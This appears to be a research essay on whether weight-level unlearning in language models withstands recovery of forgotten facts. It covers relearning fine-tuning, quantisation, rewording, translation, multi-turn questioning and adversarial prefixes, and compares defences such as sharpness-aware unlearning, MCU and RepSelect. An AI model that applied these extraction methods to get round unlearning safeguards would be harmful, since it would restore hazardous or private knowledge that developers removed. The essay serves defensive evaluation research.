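# Testing whether a language model has really forgotten: conversations, rewording and translation as limits of weight-level unlearning robustness

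## Unlearning and the ways forgotten facts come back

Machine unlearning techniques change a language model after training so that it no longer gives out chosen information, such as a person's biography, the text of a novel, or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Developers have to change the finished model because training has already used the source text to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and deleting the text does not change them.

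Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people request the deletion of information about them, including from training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) focuses on private individuals, such as someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article, because a president or pop star appears in too many documents to forget. Copyright is another legal motive, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by misuse. If a model is only trained to refuse dangerous questions, an adversary who gets around the refusal can still extract the answers. Unlearning prevents this only if it really removes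 the knowledge.

Retraining from scratch without the offending text would meet all of these demands, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks for removal under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. Each request has a 30-day deadline, so the developer cannot wait to handle both at once and would have to retrain from scratch twice.

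It still supplies the yardstick. The examples whose content the model should lose form the forget set, and those whose content it should keep form the retain set. A model trained without the forget set is the reference model, and the aim is an unlearned model that behaves just like it. A tester needs this comparison because a model that never saw a fact can still hit on it by guesswork or inference. (The term has a trap in it: Maini and colleagues use "reference model" in this sense, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for the original model before unlearning, the one that has seen everything.)

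### The objective and three ways to pursue it

Most methods fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, on an objective with two parts. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses the content of $D_f$, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model does better on $D_r$. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much $\ell_r$ counts relative to $\ell_f$. The objective does not protect the rest of the model when $\lambda = 0$, and it allows little forgetting when $\lambda$ is very large.

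Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. It reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make the correct next word less probable, but it has no stopping point. When Zhang and colleagues used it alone, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They attribute the collapse to examples the model has already forgotten, which keep changing the weights as strongly as before.

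Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones. Write $r$ for the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss for one example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes improbable. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less probable than at the start. Such ratios are not unusual, because an answer's probability is a product over all its words. Zhang and colleagues show that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient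 ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. Its forget loss is the squared distance between the activations for forget-set text and a target $c \cdot u$, where $u$ is a random direction. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, $u$ is chosen before unlearning begins and then stays fixed, and $c$ determines how far the activations move. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model.

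All three methods compute the forget loss on the exact text of the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO make a listed answer improbable after a listed question, while RMU scrambles the activations that listed passages produce. No term in the objective covers the same question reworded, translated into Hindi, or asked ten messages into a conversation. The effect may well spread to these cases anyway, since similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. Maini and colleagues warned in 2024 that an algorithm might change outputs only around a particular query, and so create "a false promise of unlearning".

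### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from seeds such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions. The forget set holds 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the experimenter's fine-tuning. The reference model therefore takes little compute to produce, by fine-tuning the same base model on the retained authors alone.

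Suppose one of them is Mirela Kostrand, an author made up here in the TOFU style. She was born in Bergen in 1958, wrote the historical novel *A Ledger of Salt*, and is the daughter of a beekeeper. The forget set contains the question "What was the occupation of Mirela Kostrand's father?" and the answer "Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper."

TOFU's main measure of forgetting, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than checking the text it writes. It divides the average probability of several wrong answers in the same form ("Mirela Kostrand's father was a carpenter") by the probability of a reworded right answer ("Mirela Kostrand's father kept bees for a living"), with an adjustment for length. If the wrong answers average 0.05 and the right one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.1 and the model favours the truth. A ratio near 1 means no preference.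 The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios across the forget set in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A low p-value means that the two distributions are detectably different, so unlearning has failed. A separate score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on other material, so a single measurement near zero makes the whole score low.

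A high p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test found no difference, and with two forgotten authors the test has only forty questions. Even so, none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, reached p = 0.05 on the two-author set. Zhang and colleagues did better with NPO, which gave reasonable results even when the forget set was half the data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report much poorer results for NPO on the twenty-author set with Llama 3. The p-value was 0.029, below their pass mark of 0.1, and utility fell from 0.62 to 0.23. Their own method did best in that comparison, so their figures for the other methods warrant some caution.

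The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests real knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so chance is 25%, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Li and colleagues reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They used CUT, a relative of RMU that pushes activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. The biology forget set consisted of scientific papers and did not include the test questions, so the forgetting carried over from the papers to the questions. This is evidence that unlearning can do more than suppress individual sentences.

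A reference model for WMDP would require a new pretraining run, so researchers use chance accuracy, 25%, as the baseline instead. This baseline is rough because ordinary biology may let a model rule out an option or two without any hazardous knowledge. A model can also score 25% either because it has lost the facts or because it produces gibberish whenever a virus comes up. Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores often overstated the success of unlearning and hid the damage to general ability, and they added free-form questions.

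MUSE takes its forget sets from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues check whether the model continues a passage word for word and whether it answers questions about the content, and score both by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They also check whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data, using the reference model as the baseline. A method can fail this test by suppressing a passage too much, since an abnormally low probability stands out as clearly as a high one. The remaining criteria, which concern the developer, are performance on retained material and how well the method handles large forget sets and successive requests. Most of the eight methods they tested reduced recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

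For the forget set, all three benchmarks pose each question in English, with no conversation before it.

### Suppression, removal and access

When a model stops answering the Kostrand question, unlearning may have erased the fact from the weights (removal) or left it there but kept it out of the output (suppression).

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) offer strong evidence of suppression in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught the TOFU authors to two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and then unlearned two of those authors, mainly by training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. Comparing activations before and after unlearning, they found that the early layers were largely intact and that the change was in the later layers, which turn internal representations into the words of a particular language. They then reversed this shift while the model was running,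 with no further training, and recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The result is limited because computing the shift requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, which an outside user does not have, and because a trained refusal may be easier to undo than scrambled activations.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in their own unlearned models and found little. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick the right WMDP answer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would make the model answer. It failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned model but needed fewer than 50 on the original, though they tried it on only one biology and one cybersecurity question. A probe that finds nothing shows only that the knowledge isn't in a form that probe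 can read. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, suspect that RMU's apparent robustness is partly rigidity, meaning that the model responds less to instructions anywhere near the topic, which looks like forgetting from the outside.

A tester who can only send text and read replies cannot determine where a fact is stored in the weights. Lizzo and Heck therefore define forgetting by what people can extract from the model. Behavioural forgetting means that the model appears to forget on a specified set of test questions, while information inaccessibility means that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated family of methods. They argue that even when wider testing is too expensive, results on a fixed benchmark support only a claim about that benchmark. That seems right, since a person who asks for deletion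 doesn't care about the particular wording of a benchmark such as TOFU.

Testing cannot prove that a fact is inaccessible, because there is always something else to try. One recovered answer that the reference model cannot produce shows that the fact survived, but a hundred failed attempts could mean either that the fact was removed or that it was thoroughly suppressed.

### One fact by five access paths

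An access path is any way of asking for the same information. Using one requires only the ability to send the model text, unlike relearning, which requires training the unlearned model a little further to bring the content back. Here are five paths to the occupation of Kostrand's father.

| Access path | What the tester sends | What a leak looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What was the occupation of Mirela Kostrand's father? | "beekeeper" |
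| Conversation | The direct question; then, after a wrong answer, a message that it is wrong and a request to try again | "beekeeper" at the second attempt |
| Rewording | How did Mirela Kostrand's father earn his living? | "He kept bees" |
| Composite question | What was the occupation of the father of the author of *A Ledger of Salt*? | "beekeeper" |
| Translation | Was war der Vater von Mirela Kostrand von Beruf? | "Imker" |

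The direct question copies the forget set, so it tests exactly what the training optimised. If the unlearned model replies "carpenter", the tester can correct it and ask the same question again in the same conversation. The model then computes its second answer from a longer input that includes its mistake and the correction. Pan and Wang found that knowledge that seemed gone in a single exchange could often come back this way. The reworded question keeps Kostrand's name but changes most of the other words, which shows whether the forgetting is tied to the original sentence or to the person.

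The composite question leaves out the author's name. Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, so gradient ascent or NPO on TOFU lowers an answer's probability only when the preceding text contains the name. To answer the composite question, the model has to connect the title to Kostrand and Kostrand to her father, and both facts are in the forget set. The model may also fail because it was never good at combining facts.

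Translating the question into German changes almost everything except the name, and the answer becomes *Imker*. Unlearning on an English forget set never directly lowered the probability of that word, and a scoring script that searches for "beekeeper" would miss it. A wrong answer in German is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to answer in German before unlearning. Evaluators therefore have to run the same five tests on the original model. They also have to run them on the reference model, because a conversation that has already mentioned hives or honey can lead any model to "beekeeper".

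## Making unlearning withstand changes to the weights

Relearning is open to anyone who holds a copy of an unlearned model and can go on training it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write it as a second optimisation that starts where unlearning stopped:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta; D_f')$$

Here $\theta_u$ stands for the weights of the unlearned model, $D_f'$ for a small subset of the forget set, and $\delta$ for the change the new training makes to the weights. The loss $\ell_{\text{relearn}}$ can be the ordinary training loss on $D_f'$.

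If a model answers a question after being trained on it, that doesn't show that the fact survived unlearning, since a model that never knew the answer would do the same. In 2024, researchers were alarmed by evidence that relearning also brings back facts that are not in the relearning text. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger split a set of facts into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on the first and asked about the second. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same procedure, reports recovery rates above 88%. In the Kostrand example, an attacker would train the model on the parents of other forgotten authors and then ask about Kostrand's father. If the model answers "beekeeper", the fact was almost certainly still in the weights, because the relearning text does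 not mention beekeeping.

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in the same year that even harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) summarises the two papers as showing that brief fine-tuning on independent or benign text from the same domain restored most unlearned models. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot recall them once someone finds a way to undo the unlearning. A user who fine-tunes such a model for an unrelated purpose might also undo the unlearning by accident. The benchmarks of the time, TOFU and MUSE, did not reveal this weakness because neither included a relearning test.

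Quantisation is a second disturbance that can also undo unlearning without anyone intending it. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values (sixteen, in the 4-bit case) so that the model needs less memory. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the permitted values are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change is lost. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group behind NPO, called this loss of unlearning a "catastrophic failure" in the title of their paper.

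### Training against the worst small change

Fan and colleagues build the attacker into the training. Suppose the relearning loss is the exact opposite of the forget loss, $\ell_{\text{relearn}} = -\ell_f$. An attacker who minimises it is then maximising $\ell_f$. Inserting this attacker into the unlearning objective gives

$$\min_{\theta}\; \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta; D_f)\Big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

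The length $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, and $\rho$ caps it. A cap is necessary because an attacker who could change the weights without limit could restore the original ones. Training now searches for weights whose forget loss stays low even after the worst change within the cap. The retain loss is still computed on the weights without $\delta$ added.

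Finding the worst change exactly would require a separate optimisation at every training step, so Fan and colleagues approximate it. Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)$, which points in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. Over a short distance the loss surface is close to a tilted plane:

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^{\top} g$$

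The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to maximise $\delta^{\top} g$. This product equals the length of $\delta$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when $\delta$ points straight along $g$ and uses the whole allowance:

$$\delta^{*} = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Putting $\delta^{*}$ back into the approximation, and using $g^{\top} g = \|g\|_2^2$, gives the worst-case forget loss:

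$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^{*}) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|g\|_2$$

The min-max problem is now an ordinary minimisation with a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of 1, but the first has a gradient of length 50 and the second a gradient of length 5. With $\rho = 0.01$, their worst-case losses are about 1.5 and 1.05. Sharpness-aware unlearning therefore favours the second model, which plain unlearning rates the same as the first.

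Lowering the penalty also lowers the curvature of the surface. The derivative of $\|g\|_2$ is $Hg/\|g\|_2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so the practical algorithm avoids computing it. At each step, the algorithm computes $g$ on a forget-set example, moves the weights by $\delta^{*}$ and computes the gradient of the forget loss again at the new point. It then returns to the starting weights and updates them with this second gradient and the gradient of the retain loss. This adds one gradient computation per step.

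Unlearning is harder to reverse when it ends in a region of weights where the forget loss is flat. Plain unlearning may stop where the loss rises steeply nearby, so that a few steps of relearning raise it enough for the old answers to return. In a flat region, the same few steps make little difference, and the attacker needs more examples or longer training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique used to find such regions, was originally meant to help models generalise. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* that a model in a flat region of its training loss tends to do better on test data that differ from the training data.

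The derivation covers only very small changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01 for the whole model, which is about one ten-millionth per weight if spread evenly over seven billion weights. An attacker can make larger changes. Raising $\rho$ doesn't solve the problem. On the Harry Potter books, the model scored 23.9 on material it should have kept when $\rho$ was 0.1, compared with 34.7 under plain NPO. Setting $\rho$ to 0.001 gave no consistent protection.

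### How much protection was left on WMDP

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B and the biology part of WMDP, with plain text on biosecurity as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. Fan and colleagues unlearned with NPO, with and without the sharpness-aware step. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. They report unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so a higher score means more forgetting and random guessing scores 0.75.

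For comparison, the original model's effectiveness would be about 0.35, based on the 65.5% accuracy that Li and colleagues measured before unlearning. The percentages below are the share of the initial gain from unlearning that remained, calculated from this baseline. They are approximate because the baseline comes from a different paper.

| Relearning samples | NPO | Gain left | NPO, sharpness-aware | Gain left |
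|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 100% | 0.74 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 57% | 0.70 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.39 | 11% | 0.50 | 39% |
| 60 | 0.37 | 6% | 0.45 | 27% |

The protection is good against 20 samples, but with 60 the sharpness-aware model loses almost three quarters of what unlearning achieved, and 60 passages of published biology are not hard to find. The variety of the relearning text also matters. Three passes over the same 20 samples left the sharpness-aware model at 0.59, while one pass over 60 samples, which involves the same amount of training, left it at 0.45. Plain NPO ended at 0.37 in both cases.

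Both models had lost a lot of general ability before any relearning. Accuracy on MMLU was 44% with plain NPO and 42% with the sharpness-aware version, compared with the 58.5% that Li and colleagues measured for the original model.

Fan and colleagues also tried adding the penalty $\rho\|g\|_2$ directly to the loss. This gave 0.61, 0.44 and 0.43 after the three relearning runs, better than plain NPO but well short of 0.70 in the first run. Moving the weights and measuring the gradient at the new point evidently has an effect that the tilted-plane approximation leaves out.

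Results with other methods and other data were less encouraging. RMU fell from 0.66 to 0.39 after relearning on 20 samples, and the sharpness-aware version of RMU scored only 0.42. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, whereas relearning can change all of them. On the news articles in MUSE, unlearning with NPO reduced the score for word-for-word recall from 58.3 to zero. Relearning brought it back to 56.6, or to 51.5 when the unlearning had used sharpness-aware training. Sharpness-aware training did help when the relearning text came from news, arithmetic or film-review datasets unrelated to the forget set. Fan and colleagues also report that it helped against adversarial prompts, which change the input rather than the weights.

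Two later groups retested the method and found little benefit for NPO. Xiao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the forget-set facts for up to 100 passes and tested it on the remaining 20%. On WMDP biology, accuracy returned to 66.7% after NPO and 61.9% after sharpness-aware NPO, compared with 64.0% for the original model. On the cybersecurity questions, the sharpness-aware version recovered slightly more than the plain one. This attack is much harsher than one pass over 60 samples, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones, but they do show that the protection soon fails as retraining increases.

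Sondej and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns, token by token, to the right answer. After relearning, it was 15.6% for sharpness-aware NPO and 14.8% for plain NPO, against 16.8% for a model that had never undergone unlearning. This is weaker evidence against sharpness-aware NPO than it looks, because there was hardly any forgetting to protect. The team stopped every method once its predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a small fixed amount, and under that limit plain NPO had lowered the probability only from 16.0% to 13.7% before relearning.

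### Common and rare directions in the activations

By 2026 researchers had turned from the shape of the loss surface to where unlearning makes its changes. Both recent accounts start from the activations that forget-set text produces inside the model. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. A few of these directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. When Sondej and colleagues translated components for WMDP biology into words, the dominant ones gave general terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and very common words such as "the". The minor ones responded to specific details, for instance a laboratory technique for one strain of rotavirus.

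Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning mostly repairs them, often by more than 90%. Their theoretical analysis gives the recovered share of the change along component $k$ as approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If one component has a hundred times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first it has undone only 3% along the second. The reason is that every passage about viruses moves the weights in much the same way along the dominant components, so an attacker with any virus text can repair them. The formula rests on a simplified, linear model of training and on the assumption that the attacker's text resembles the forget set.

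Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that the loss acts mainly on what remains. Used alone, MCU helps little, since RMU with MCU returned to 53.9% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning, compared with 54.6% for RMU without it. The strong results come from combining MCU with two other techniques. One turns the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers away from their original direction, and the other, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, filters common directions out of the weight updates. Without MCU, these two techniques held accuracy after relearning to 37.2%, and adding MCU lowered it to 31.6%. The original model scored 57.6%, and chance is 25%. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware training lowered accuracy further on this dataset,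 to 28.5%, but gave worse results on the biology questions.

A control experiment supports the component-based explanation. Removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the leading ones left accuracy after relearning at about 37%, no better than removing none.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU against relearning on part of the forget-set facts and against an attack designed specifically for MCU, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The activation attack raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 25.8% to 28.7%, compared with a rise from 25.2% to 58.6% for a model unlearned by gradient ascent. They left quantisation to future work.

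RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues, applies the same idea to the weight updates. They simulated an attacker and found that 34% of its update, within the components they analysed, fell in the top 50 components. The share was 33–41% for existing unlearning methods, which therefore made their changes where relearning would overwrite them, and about 6% for RepSelect.

RepSelect first trains a small temporary add-on to the model for one pass on the forget set, to bring out the unwanted content. With the add-on active, it accumulates the unlearning gradient for each feed-forward module over the whole forget set and finds the gradient's 512 strongest directions. It then multiplies the part of the gradient along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512. For a direction twenty times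 as strong as the weakest, this shrinks the gradient's part to 5% of its original size. RepSelect does this on both the input and output sides of each module, changes the weights once and discards the add-on.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect against more disturbances than the other work described here, most of them on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP biology. The answer probability was 2.0% after unlearning. Ten passes of relearning on separate hazardous facts raised it to at most 3.8%, compared with 16.8% for the model without unlearning. The probability was 1.9% after 4-bit quantisation, 2.0% after 8-bit quantisation and 2.1% after fine-tuning on harmless biology text. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and trained only in the rarer directions raised it to 2.7%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.640 to 0.638.

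These are the best figures so far, with some qualifications. After relearning, the model's written answers had a 16.9% word overlap with the correct ones, down from 28.3% without unlearning, a smaller difference than the probabilities suggest. RepSelect was also much less durable on tendencies than on knowledge. After relearning, the probability of harmful responses about animal abuse was only 13% lower than without unlearning. The quantisation result covers one model and one dataset. It provides little evidence about whether RepSelect withstands rounding better than NPO, because NPO had forgotten so little under the same limit on side effects.

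A model's resistance to one kind of weight change is poor evidence that it will resist another. In their later benchmark study of twelve methods, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues found that NPO and its relatives generally held up better against relearning on the forget set, while RMU and its relatives held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A tester therefore needs several altered copies of the unlearned model. One should be retrained on some of the forgotten facts, with the rest held back for questions. Another should be fine-tuned on an unrelated task, and a third quantised to the precision that users will run. The tester should ask every copy the same questions as the unaltered model, so that any difference in score comes from the weights.

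## Why that protection may not extend to new inputs

Sharpness-aware training changes the weights and keeps the forget-set questions as they are. A user who rewords a question does the opposite. Each situation has its own worst case. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the access paths that a tester wants to cover, and $p_\theta(a)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the fact when someone asks by path $a$:

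$$\underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta; D_f)}_{\text{worst-case forget loss}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; p_\theta(a)}_{\text{worst-case leakage}}$$

Sharpness-aware training lowers the worst-case forget loss under small changes to the model's weights. Someone who can only send text to the model changes the input instead, looking for a prompt that leaks the information it was trained to forget. Worst-case forget loss and worst-case leakage both cover the direct question put to the unaltered model. Beyond that case, neither bounds the other without an assumption about how the model represents its inputs.

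### An example with two weights

Suppose a very small model turns each question $x$ into two numbers, $f(x)$, and has two weights, $w$. The score for "beekeeper" is $w \cdot f(x)$, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ into a probability. The direct question about Mirela Kostrand's father has $f = (1, 0)$. The reworded question, which asks how he earned his living, has $f = (0.6, 0.8)$. Before unlearning, $w = (4, 4)$, so the scores are 4 and 5.6, and the model answers "beekeeper" to both questions with a probability above 0.98.

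Unlearning uses only the direct question. The gradient of that question's score with respect to $w$ is $f$, so training lowers the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose training stops at $w = (-4, 4)$. The direct question then scores −4, which gives "beekeeper" a probability of 0.018. The most harmful weight change of length 1 raises the score to −3 and the probability to 0.047, so the unlearning is robust at that radius. The reworded question still scores $-2.4 + 3.2 = 0.8$, which gives "beekeeper" a probability of 0.69.

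Sharpness-aware training would not have revealed the problem. The change it guards against also points along the gradient, so it involves only the first weight. The training can push that weight further down, but the weight would have to reach about −10.2 before the reworded question fell below 0.05, and answers to any retained question that relies on the same weight would get worse.

A rewording that the model represents in nearly the same way is a different matter. With $f = (0.98, 0.2)$ the score is −3.12 and the probability 0.04. To see why this question is safe, translate the change of input into a change of weights. Replacing $f$ with $f'$ adds $w \cdot (f' - f)$ to the score. The shortest weight change that would add as much to the direct question's score is

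$$\delta = \frac{w \cdot (f' - f)}{\|f\|_2^2}\, f$$

| Question | $f(x)$ | Probability before | Probability after | Length of equivalent weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Close rewording | (0.98, 0.2) | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Distant rewording | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 4.8 |

The close rewording has the same effect as a weight change of length 0.88, which is inside the radius of 1, so the protection covers it. The distant rewording corresponds to a change of length 4.8, which is far outside that radius. If representations have length 1 and the rewording turns the representation away from the direct question towards the second feature, robustness at radius 1 guarantees protection only up to an angle of about 13 degrees.

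The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose the direct question has $f = (10, 0)$, the reworded one has $f = (9.8, 2)$, and unlearning ends at $w = (-0.4, 0)$. The model then gives "beekeeper" a probability of about 0.02 on both questions, so neither reveals the answer. Adding 1 to the first weight raises the direct question's score to 6 and its probability to 0.998. A model can therefore pass every test on these two inputs and still recover the answer after a small amount of relearning.

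Real networks have many layers, but the same difficulty appears in theory that predates language-model unlearning. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) relates flatness in the weights $W$ to changes in the inputs. If a matrix $A$ shifts every input $x$ to $x + Ax$, then $W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x$, so the shift is equivalent to adding $WA$ to the weights. Flatness limits the average change in loss under such a shift. But the same matrix has to move all the inputs, whereas rewording moves each question in its own direction. If two nearby inputs move at right angles, only a very large $A$ can produce both moves, and the bound becomes "almost vacuous". An average can also hide a large change on one example, which for unlearning might be one person's home address.

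Experiments on classifiers trained to withstand altered inputs support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a training scheme that stopped early had the flattest loss surface but did not produce the most robust model on test inputs. Flatness narrowed the gap between robustness on the training inputs and robustness on new ones, so it helped only if robustness on the training inputs was already high. By analogy, flatness should protect better against reworded questions when the forget set already contains some rewordings.

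### When the protection does carry over

The best direct evidence that the protection carries over to new inputs comes from Fan and colleagues. They tested their models unlearned on WMDP biology by adding computer-optimised text before the questions to make the models answer. Plain NPO lost much of its effect with these prefixes, while sharpness-aware NPO lost none.

To find out why, they compared the unlearned and original models' predictions at each token of the output, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under plain NPO, the divergence was small for the first few tokens, so the unlearned model still began its answers much as the original would. A model predicts each token from those before it, so an attack that recovers the start of an answer makes the rest easier to recover. Sharpness-aware training also changed the predictions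 for the first tokens. This is a plausible mechanism for the protection, and it doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question, so it might help with other inputs too.

One reason for caution is that an adversarial prefix leaves the wording of the original question unchanged, so it tests a different kind of change from a rewording or a translation. Another is that protection against prefixes did not always come with protection against relearning. Fan and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which averages the forget loss over random weight changes instead of training against the worst one. The prefixes did not reduce that model's unlearning effectiveness either, but after three passes of relearning on 20 samples its effectiveness was 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the sharpness-aware model.

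*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) offers broader support by comparing attacks on a model's internals with attacks through its input. Success rates for pruning (deleting some weights), fine-tuning on harmless data and direct interference with activations all correlated with success rates for input attacks. Tampering results also helped to predict how well private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, would work. Adding tampering results to a regression model based on other input attacks improved its estimates of how successful the worst input attack would be.

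This is a good reason to run weight tests even on a model that users can reach only by text. It is consistent with the two-weight example, because fine-tuning can move the weights much further than the radius used in sharpness-aware training, and a model in the example that withstood a weight change of length 4.8 would also have withstood the distant rewording. But a correlation does not limit how much any one model can leak, and a tester usually has to judge one model.

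### Attacks in one message and in several

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested sharpness-aware NPO against several attacks. It did well against one and badly against another. They unlearned Llama-2-7B on a forget set that included reworded WMDP biology questions and requests from two collections of harmful prompts. A second language model judged whether each reply was harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of replies it labelled harmful. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the tested model refused.

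| Model | Automated single-turn attack | Multi-turn test | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.242 | 0.878 |
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.219 | 1.000 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.102 | 0.326 | 0.956 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 0.006 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| DOOR | 0.236 | 0.188 | 0.936 |
| PRISM | 0.000 | 0.196 | 1.000 |

Sharpness-aware NPO almost eliminated the single-turn attack but barely changed the multi-turn success rate, which was 0.241 compared with 0.242 for the original model. Someone who ran only the single-turn attack would have concluded that the model was safe. The success rates of a third attack's two variants fell less sharply, from 0.382 to 0.325 and from 0.386 to 0.307.

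The table also shows that plain NPO did at least as well as sharpness-aware NPO on the single-turn test, so sharpness-awareness does not explain the single-turn result. Plain NPO was also slightly better on the multi-turn test. In the same paper, sharpness-awareness did help against relearning. After 100 steps of relearning on the Harry Potter books, the score for word-for-word recall was 15.6 with sharpness-aware NPO and 20.6 with plain NPO. The relearning test used different data and a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the argument that resistance to weight changes and resistance to new inputs are separate properties.

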